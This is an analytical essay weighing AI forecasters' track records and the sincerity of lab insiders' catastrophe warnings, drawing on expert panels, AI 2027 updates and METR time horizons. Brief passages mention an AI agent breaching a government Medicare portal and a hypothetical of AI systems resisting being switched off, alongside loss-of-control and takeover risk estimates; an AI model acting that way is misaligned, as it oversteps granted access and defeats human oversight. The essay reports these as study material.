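Christiano's 15% and the panel's 1% measure different things. Christiano estimated the chance of losing control of AI within three years, including cases where people permanently lose control but survive. The panel estimated the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. Christiano also averaged over every pace of progress he thought possible, whereas the panel's figure assumes rapid progress. Comparing the two requires knowing how likely a loss of control would be to kill a tenth of humanity before the deadline. If that chance is one in fifteen, Christiano's 15% becomes 1%, matching the panel's figure. If it is one in two, his figure becomes 7.5%. He has said that many deaths during or soon after a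 takeover are reasonably likely, so he and the panel probably disagree, but the size of the disagreement is unknown.

Hubinger's estimate is easier to compare with the panel's. Hubinger gives extinction by 2036 a probability above 10%, and extinction would count as the panel's catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity. He must therefore give that catastrophe a probability above 10% too. The median expert gives it only 5% by 2050, even if progress is rapid, and no mixture of slow and rapid scenarios can raise that figure, so Hubinger and the median expert do contradict each other.

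A median also doesn't show how widely forecasts vary. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts across all its questions to disagreement between experts, and half to each expert's own uncertainty. It also reports that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. Either the panel or the leaders had the pace badly wrong, so the panel's record on AI progress is important.

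In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Assuming the same chance every year, the panel's forecast works out to about 6% a year (1 − 0.4^(1/15)). A solution within a year or so doesn't prove the forecast was bad, but a forecaster who had said 30% a year now deserves more trust on this subject.

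### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the biggest surprises were in AI. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
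| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were less accurate on every question. How much this should shift trust towards the experts depends on whether the four results count as separate evidence. If they do, multiplying the probabilities in each column gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. But all four results have a common cause, since language models improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Treated as a single result with the average probabilities, they give a ratio of about 2.5. The right ratio is somewhere between the two, probably nearer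 2.5.

The experts had no such advantage on other subjects. In climate technology, the median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Specialists predicted faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and this made them more accurate only in AI. The AI experts' better forecasts may therefore be partly due to a habit of expecting rapid progress in one's own field, which happened to be right this time.

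The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Assuming no change would also have correctly predicted no AI catastrophe in every past year, so we can learn little about rare disasters from such a score.

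The organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the most accurate quarter of participants held much the same views on the risks to 2100 as the least accurate quarter. The correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because there were only 38 questions, most of them not about AI, and with so few, luck can easily outweigh small differences in skill. Still, the tournament's scores give no reason to prefer the 0.38% estimate over the 3% one, or the reverse.

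### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 that a different group made around the start of that year. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited the group's 421 members, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. If worried people exaggerate how fast AI is moving, this group should have predicted faster progress than occurred.

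| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
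| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The participants forecast AI abilities well, and their larger errors were mostly underestimates. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from biological, chemical and nuclear misuse to "high", which it did. They overestimated public concern. The results are evidence that people who fear catastrophe can forecast AI tests well, at least a year ahead, but not that the fear made them accurate, because participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

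### The time-horizon test in 2026

METR's time-horizon test measures how hard a software task an AI system can manage, based on how long human experts take to do each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 80% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed four times out of five. The model is usually several times faster than a person, so a three-hour horizon does not mean that it works for three hours.

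LEAP's eighth wave, which opened on 20 April 2026, asked how long the best 80% horizon would be by the end of the year, when the best so far was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's year-end forecast within three weeks of the survey's opening and was less than half an hour below the other two. Stronger models have come out since, so the final result will almost certainly be above all three.

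The forecasts had a reasonable basis in past progress. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the average pace since 2019. But recent progress had been faster, and a doubling every four months would have led to about 6.4 hours. Forecasters who extended the longer trend missed this acceleration.

Cotra, who came third in the 2025 contest, made a similar mistake. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. These figures use METR's easier standard, which requires success half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on 5 March, Cotra (2026) reports that a new model had already reached about 12 hours and calls her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. She did not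 take the 12 hours literally, because so few of the tasks were long enough to test it, and the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The test has other limits that affect what an underestimate on it means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold gains. Task length may therefore double steadily even when ability improves unevenly.

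The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections of the METR trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google on tasks that AI completes there 80% of the time. The projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Someone could therefore predict METR's test correctly and still be far too optimistic about what AI can do in a working laboratory.

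METR published a new version in November, with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are quickly getting better at AI research, while their progress is becoming harder to measure. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasters underestimated progress on tasks that a computer can mark, but there is much less evidence of how well they forecast progress on other tasks.

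### "AI 2027" and its moving dates

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) at the AI Futures Project, is the best-known dated forecast of an intelligence explosion. It describes a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and his coauthor Eli Lifland is a forecaster.

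The group thought 2027 was the single most likely year for superintelligence to arrive, which is different from the year by which they thought it more likely than not. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the total chance doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2029. Many newspapers missed this distinction and later reported that the group had been confident of 2027 and then backed away.

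The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the years by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence. In recent years they have used that term to mean AI that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
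| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for its first year. In February 2026 they estimated measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July they had raised the estimate to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, but the best score on SWE-Bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. At 75% of the predicted pace, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and the start of 2027 would become 28, and AI would begin to take over AI research in about August 2027.

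The group graded its own predictions, and some grades depend on judgement. Progress in METR's time horizons was 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against one curve and 0.66 times when measured against another. The group had originally published the second curve, which contained an error, but an outside examiner might have insisted on using it. Still, the group stated its predictions in enough detail for anyone to check, which few of its critics or allies have done.

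Forecasters then moved their dates earlier again in 2026. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed Kokotajlo's date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) attributes this mainly to faster growth in time horizons and impressive new coding agents. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had worked on the original forecast and expected slower progress than the others, moved its own date for superhuman programmers from 2032 to 2031. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and reported feeling somewhat more confident.

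Lifland and colleagues made a much larger change less than three months later, on 10 November. They now all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main cause was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

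Good forecasters change their dates when new evidence arrives, and if they can predict the direction of their next change, they should already have made it. The group's dates moved later during a slow 2025 and earlier during a fast 2026, which is consistent with good forecasting. The size of the latest change is more worrying. If the group's model assigned a 4% probability to something that happened, then either an unlikely event occurred or the model was wrong, and the group itself looked for faults in the model. The new dates also rely on METR's study, which outsiders can't fully check because of its redactions.

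Kokotajlo's forecasts look steadier over a longer period. Since November 2020, the year by which he sees even odds has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030, although he has changed exactly which event he was forecasting several times. Lifland's moved from 2060 to the 2030s, partly because, as he wrote in 2022, he had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU", the same tests on which progress surprised the tournament's forecasters. Kokotajlo was right earlier than nearly everyone on the tournament's panel that AI would advance quickly in the 2020s. But his record gives little guidance on whether the decisive year is 2027 or 2030, because he has changed his own mind about it several times.

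### From forecasting abilities to forecasting catastrophe

A forecast of catastrophe combines two judgements:

P(catastrophe) = P(very capable AI by the date) × P(catastrophe, if AI is that capable)

A forecaster's record on AI test scores bears almost entirely on the first factor, the chance that powerful AI arrives, rather than the second, the chance that it then causes extinction. For dates far in the future, the first factor may hardly matter. The sceptics in the 2023 project already gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. If they had been certain of it and left the second factor unchanged, their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 would have risen only from 0.12% to 0.13% (0.12% ÷ 0.9). A superforecaster's failure to predict AI's result in the mathematics Olympiad therefore does not show that their view of extinction by 2100 is wrong.

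A forecaster who misjudges the speed of AI progress can greatly misjudge the risk of a catastrophe in the next few years. Suppose she gives very capable AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 and, if it arrives, a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by that date. The overall risk is 0.1%. If past underestimates of progress persuade her to raise the first number to 50%, the risk becomes 1%, even though she thinks AI is no more dangerous than before. Low estimates of near-term risk from people who expected slow progress should therefore count for less, especially for the nearest dates.

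The factors are not entirely separate, because people will be less prepared for AI that arrives sooner. LEAP's median expert puts the risk by 2100 at 2% if slow progress is certain and 10% if rapid progress is certain. Being right about speed could justify that large increase, but no record of forecasting speed could justify going from 10% to the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, because that step depends on what a superintelligence would want and whether anyone could stop it.

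Some of the panels' questions come closer to those matters. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, but the question is still about ability. LEAP asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031, which implies roughly a 16% chance by that year. The median superforecaster gave it 70% by 2050. Such an event could come from a faulty power grid or a cyberattack and involve no misaligned AI, so the causes of these events would matter as much as their number. If AI systems caused several such events by 2031 while resisting attempts to switch them off, forecasters who had trusted people to keep control would have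 been wrong about the second factor.

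## Whether motives explain the warnings

A forecaster's record can't show whether AI would turn against people, so many listeners judge the warnings by the speakers' motives. Critics accuse AI companies of talking about extinction to sell their products or win rules that favour them. The speakers' defenders point to what some of them gave up.

### The marketing charge

A company that calls its product a threat to humanity is also calling it extraordinarily powerful, which may matter more to investors than the threat. The timing of the warnings in 2026 looked suspicious. Nolan reports that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, and that OpenAI was preparing its own sale. On 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

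Anthropic presented its share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Its filing devoted 93 of 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 for the rocket and AI company SpaceX. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies have to disclose risks to investors, and a long list gives some protection if shareholders later sue, so a cynical company would be about as likely as a sincere one to include such a warning.

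Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the shares began trading 34% higher. So the warnings did not scare buyers away, but the sale doesn't show that they attracted any. Anthropic's revenue growth was reason enough to want the shares. Its yearly revenue rate had reached $65 billion by August, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025, according to Kahn's (2026) *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

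Some of the warnings are poor advertising. A company can demonstrate its model's abilities with a mathematical proof, without warning customers that the model might kill them. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for making superintelligence safe also damages the reputation for safety that distinguishes the company from its competitors. Kahn reports that the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for the public's negative view of AI, which Baker feared was hurting AI companies' business. Amodei replied that the cause was a "crisis of trust", and that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised. Talk of danger might impress investors and alarm everyone else, but if Baker is right, it isn't obvious that such talk helps the companies financially.

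Comparing what insiders say in public and in private would be more revealing. People running a marketing campaign would sound alarmed in public and calm among themselves. Coxon said senior colleagues did the opposite, expressing fear privately and choosing milder words for the press. Axios reporters who had talked with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months found them "increasingly spooked". This is only testimony, and a conversation with a reporter is not fully private. Still, it is evidence against the claim that the warnings are marketing, which leaked messages of executives laughing at the danger would support.

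### The regulatory capture charge

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving some of the companies in it. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, after the company's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. Sacks said Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025).

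He explained how this would work when he objected to Amodei's proposal for compulsory risk assessments, outside audits and government power to block training or releases. He said these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.015% of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $20 million.

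People who favour regulation have the same worry. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026), published in *The New Republic*, argues that AI needs rules but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't devise them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but finds that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. For example, Amodei wants the government to require every leading company to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

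Amodei's answer, as Kahn reports it, is that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and spare smaller ones. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 is some evidence of this. The law makes AI companies publish their safety protocols, but only if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke*. The start-up in the example would be exempt from such a rule. But supporting the law is weak evidence of Amodei's sincerity if the law mostly requires what Anthropic was already doing. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next. That would slow Anthropic down, but it might also make the leader harder to overtake if it applied equally to every company.

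Sacks does not always claim that the motive is commercial. In March 2026 he allowed that Anthropic might be acting from ideology, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group. He still called it regulatory capture, arguing that permits for models and chips would protect big companies from new rivals. That is a reasonable objection to a policy, but it concerns the effects of the rules and is not evidence that anyone is lying about the danger. Rules that address a real danger can also benefit some companies, as fire codes benefit sprinkler makers.

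### What a sacrifice shows

Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, or become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said. Forlini wrote that Coxon gave up his shares, though more exactly he gave up the chance to own them by leaving before they vested.

A statement is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker gives up something to make it, because someone who doesn't believe it has less reason to make the sacrifice. Suppose that, among people in Coxon's situation, 30% of those who believed the warnings would give up the equity, but only 5% of those who merely found it useful to sound worried would. The sacrifice is then six times as likely from a sincere person. Someone who began with even odds that Coxon was sincere should move to 6 to 1, or 86%, and someone who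 began at 1 to 4 should move to 6 to 4, or 60%.

These numbers are invented, and the ratio of 6 may be too high. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, so he would gain if talk of powerful AI raised the company's value, although his post attacked OpenAI as well. He also became famous, and some people would give up money for fame. If the prospect of fame raised the share of cynics willing to leave from 5% to 15%, the ratio would fall to 2. But he could hardly have counted on an audience of over 100 million, since Sharma's resignation in February had received much less attention.

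Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, agrees that there was some coordination. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Lambert suspects that he also asked AI safety groups to promote the post. But Lambert thinks Coxon acted in good faith and that nobody involved expected the post to spread so widely. A sincere person who wants to be heard has as much reason to contact a newspaper as a cynical one, so the planning is little evidence either way.

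### Those who kept their jobs and shares

Hubinger, Marks and others agreed with Coxon but stayed at Anthropic. On the numbers above, 70% of sincere believers and 95% of cynics would stay, so a sincere believer is 0.74 times as likely to stay as a cynic. If the probability that someone is sincere starts at 50%, learning that they stayed lowers it only to 42%. The drop is small because most sincere people would stay too. They may need the salary, or think they can do more good from inside.

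What they said is also evidence of whether they are sincere. Suppose a sincere employee is three times as likely as a cynic to announce, shortly before a huge share sale, that the company has no plan for its central safety problem. The combined ratio is then 0.74 × 3, or 2.2, which raises a 50% probability of sincerity to 69%. Hubinger's post is therefore decent evidence that he means it, though weaker evidence than Coxon's departure.

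Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so when the share sale brought in billions. The question is a little unfair, since no one employee could make the world safer by giving up shares. But a cynic could have made the same offer without risk, so Thomas's statement adds almost nothing to the evidence.

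Executives have more to gain from favourable rules and high share prices than most of their staff do. Karpf wrote of Amodei, "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Existing holders supplied only about 24 million shares, worth roughly $2 billion, of the 980 million on offer, so few of them cashed out in the sale. Those who kept their shares still gained when the price rose.

Some of Anthropic's positions have also caused problems for the company and its leaders. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that the Pentagon deemed the company a supply chain risk when it refused to remove guardrails from its models. That dispute was not about extinction, but it shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept serious trouble to keep its rules. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, describes AI leaders as a growing political liability in Washington, which would be an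 odd result if their warnings were a lobbying strategy. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by six weeks. Amodei disclosed the delay 11 days after the shares began trading. Announcing it before the sale would have been stronger evidence of sincerity, because the company would have risked more.

Sacks proposed a harder test in September when he told the companies that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they could "form a cartel". He has a point, because a cynic might also ask for a slowdown that comes with legal favours. But a company that stopped alone could expect its rivals to continue. Coxon said that staff at Anthropic justify the race this way, believing that no rival would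 act as responsibly. Sincere and cynical executives can both use that argument, so their decision to keep building is weak evidence about what they believe.

Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, concluded from years of weighing corporate claims that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking" (Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Karpf also thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, although he strongly opposes Amodei's plan. These are impressions, but Karpf's deserves some weight because his opposition gave him a strong reason to call Amodei a fraud.

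### Pressure to say less

Insiders also have reasons to understate their fears. One is the non-disparagement agreement, in which a departing employee promises not to criticise the company. Commenting on Christiano's September statement, a reader asked whether he had signed one when he left OpenAI in 2021. Christiano answered that he had signed the company's standard agreement and had never addressed it publicly. According to one reader's summary, the agreement also imposed a lifetime ban on interfering with OpenAI's relationships with staff and investors, and let the company make a person's shares worthless if they disclosed the agreement. Christiano disputed that legal and practical analysis, and said he no longer owned any OpenAI shares. OpenAI dropped these clauses in 2024 and released most former employees from them, so they explain older silences better than recent ones.

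Agreements that stop departing researchers from speaking out make their silence less reassuring. Suppose that without such agreements, 50% of departing researchers would warn the public if the danger were real, and 10% would if it were not. One researcher's silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or 0.56, which is modest evidence of safety. If agreements stop four in five of those who would have spoken, the shares who warn fall to 10% and 2%. The ratio for silence rises to 0.90 ÷ 0.98, or 0.92, which is barely evidence of safety.

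Company directors usually watch their words too. Readers of Christiano's statement took a note of his to mean that he had softened the statement's tone because of his new position. One mocked him for this, and another thought people should know about it so they could guess what he would otherwise have written. A third found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing. If his role did mute him, he was probably at least as worried as the statement suggests. But adjectives are easier to soften than percentages, so this is a poor reason to raise his estimates of 4% and 15%.

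Staff below that level may also feel pressure, since nearly a quarter of the July letter's first signatories withheld their names. In his resignation letter, Sharma wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" (Tech Brew, 2026). He also cited crises other than AI, so he may not have meant pressure to hide AI's dangers.

### Sincere and wrong together

Even if all the speakers are sincere, they could have talked one another into their views. Lambert, who considers the chance of extinction too low to be worth discussing, writes that people at OpenAI and especially Anthropic work with a "religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress. Many of them bet on AI before almost anyone else and have repeatedly been right, which he thinks makes them too sure about what comes next. His evidence is his own encounters and those of his friends, not a study. He also has a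 stake in the debate, since he supports freely downloadable models and fears that the government will restrict them.

Karpf calls AI safety "a very small world", which fits the field's shared reading and the ties that many experts in the 2022 tournament had to effective altruism. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* describes two kinds of AI laboratory employee, those who believe AI will kill everyone without them and those who believe it will save everyone because of them. Either belief makes their work seem momentous, which would give them a reason to hold on to it. But this is a commentator's sketch, and nobody has measured how common either kind of employee is.

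Coxon provided better evidence that culture matters, perhaps unintentionally. Nolan reports Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understand the risks well. The two companies build similar systems, so if fear came only from seeing what the systems can do, their staff should be about equally afraid. Worried people may choose Anthropic, or its staff may learn the worry from one another. In either case, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be. This is one man's comparison, though, and he spent only four months at Anthropic.

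Culture and money can also make people too calm. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic sometimes had "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. Karpf worries about the outside evaluators Amodei wants to place inside AI companies. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects an evaluator paid a fifth as much to apply for one eventually. An evaluator who hopes to be hired has a reason not to find too much wrong. Karpf gives no data to support this argument. The best data on how money affects expert judgement come from other fields, such as the study of cancer drugs that Goldman cites, and suggest that the effect can be strong. Nobody has measured whether pay and status reassure AI researchers more than their colleagues alarm them.

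Evidence of sincerity should therefore have a limited effect on how likely a listener thinks the danger is. Suppose that in a laboratory where alarm is common, an honest researcher has a 60% chance of becoming convinced of the danger if it is real, and a 40% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a listener who initially thought the danger was 10% likely should move to about 14%, even with complete proof that the researcher is sincere.

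## What insiders can see, and how earlier insider warnings turned out

An honest warning counts for more if the speaker has seen evidence that others have not. In its September report on Coxon, Hubinger and Marks, Axios argued that it "seems reckless not to take them seriously" because they see models before the public does. In the same report, Axios called their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

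### How far ahead insiders are

Staff at an AI company can use its models before release, read internal test results, and find out what the company plans to train next and how far safety work lags behind. Kahn reports that in September OpenAI admitted it did not yet know how to reach fully automated AI research safely. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Outsiders can't test the models that worried these sources, and people who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues.

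Some of what insiders knew in 2026 became public within weeks, and some took most of the year. OpenAI published its mid-August figures on how much its researchers used agents about three weeks later. About three months passed before the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in February, and the company published the record in November. These examples probably understate the delay, because they include only what became public. The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's study is still private.

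After a company releases a model, outsiders can test it, and before long they can download something similar. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general ability. Its *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking at six to seven months. If a company tests a model internally for three months before release, outsiders could download and examine one of similar general ability about seven months after insiders first used it.

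A six-month lead helps insiders forecast the next year much more than the next decade. If progress is steady, they have already seen half of what the public will see in the next 12 months, but only a twentieth of what it will see in the next ten years.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates in November in response to METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Anthropic's staff had presumably noticed the speed-up while it was happening, which suggests that insiders learn of some developments before outside forecasters do.

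### Knowing how soon and knowing how dangerous

All of this helps insiders judge when very capable AI will arrive. They have less of an advantage in judging whether such AI would cause a catastrophe. They know some relevant things before anyone else, such as how models behave in alignment tests, whether monitoring still works and whether managers skip precautions under pressure. But they have no superintelligence to examine, and no special knowledge of the governments and armies that might have to stop one.

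Many people without access to private evidence give estimates no lower than those of insiders, which suggests that such evidence isn't the main reason for high estimates. Hinton gave a 20% chance of catastrophe two years after leaving Google, and the specialists who met in February 2026 gave a median of 25% for extinction or disempowerment from any cause. Christiano published his estimates of 4% and 15% on the day he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, so what its directors see probably had little influence on them. Some people who have had access aren't alarmed. LeCun is unworried after years at Meta, though he left before the models of 2026.

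A better test would compare staff at one company who have used its unreleased models with colleagues who haven't. Another test will be possible by September 2027, when outsiders should know much of what insiders knew a year earlier. If outsiders then expect powerful AI sooner but don't think it is more dangerous than they did before, the insiders' private knowledge was mainly about how fast AI was advancing.

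### The certainty trough

Working closely with a technology can also change how sure people are about it. In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) described how uncertainty varies with distance from the technical work. The people who produce the knowledge are fairly uncertain, because they remember the awkward results and unsolved problems. Committed users one step away are the most certain, because they hear the conclusions without the doubts. They form the trough in MacKenzie's graph of uncertainty against distance. Uncertainty rises again among people who distrust the institution or favour a rival technology.

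For AI, this predicts that the people who train and test models will trust them less than executives, investors and business customers do. It does not predict that these insiders will expect a catastrophe, because someone who is unsure how a system will behave should also be unsure that it will kill everyone.

The insiders' hedging in 2026 fits this pattern fairly well. Hubinger gave only a lower limit, Christiano said he had no precise model, and Wolfe did not know his own probability. Marks's impression that senior staff are more worried fits less well if seniority takes people away from daily experiments. But senior staff may still do research and may see results from more teams. The pattern also doesn't explain why some people far from the work are so certain. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, expect extinction and do not build frontier models.

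O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey of AI researchers supports MacKenzie, but they did not measure how close each person was to the technology, and their nearest substitute was the type of employer. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. If researchers in firms are the closest to the technology, this is the opposite of what MacKenzie's graph predicts. But many of them may apply AI rather than build it, which would put them in the trough.

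People who build a system can also miss its faults. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found that they were sometimes worse than users at spotting the shortcomings of their own models. She also found it hard to separate producers from users. An AI researcher who spends the day directing AI agents is similarly hard to classify.

### Challenger: a warning that was too mild

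The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, that working engineers at NASA had put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at about 1 in 100, while managers had put it at about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' estimate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

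Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The confident managers fit MacKenzie's trough, but the manufacturer's engineers don't, because they were as close to the engines as anyone. Their estimate of the chance of engine failure was still about 33 times lower than that of Marshall's engineers. The company's interest in its product may have influenced their estimate more than their closeness to the engines did.

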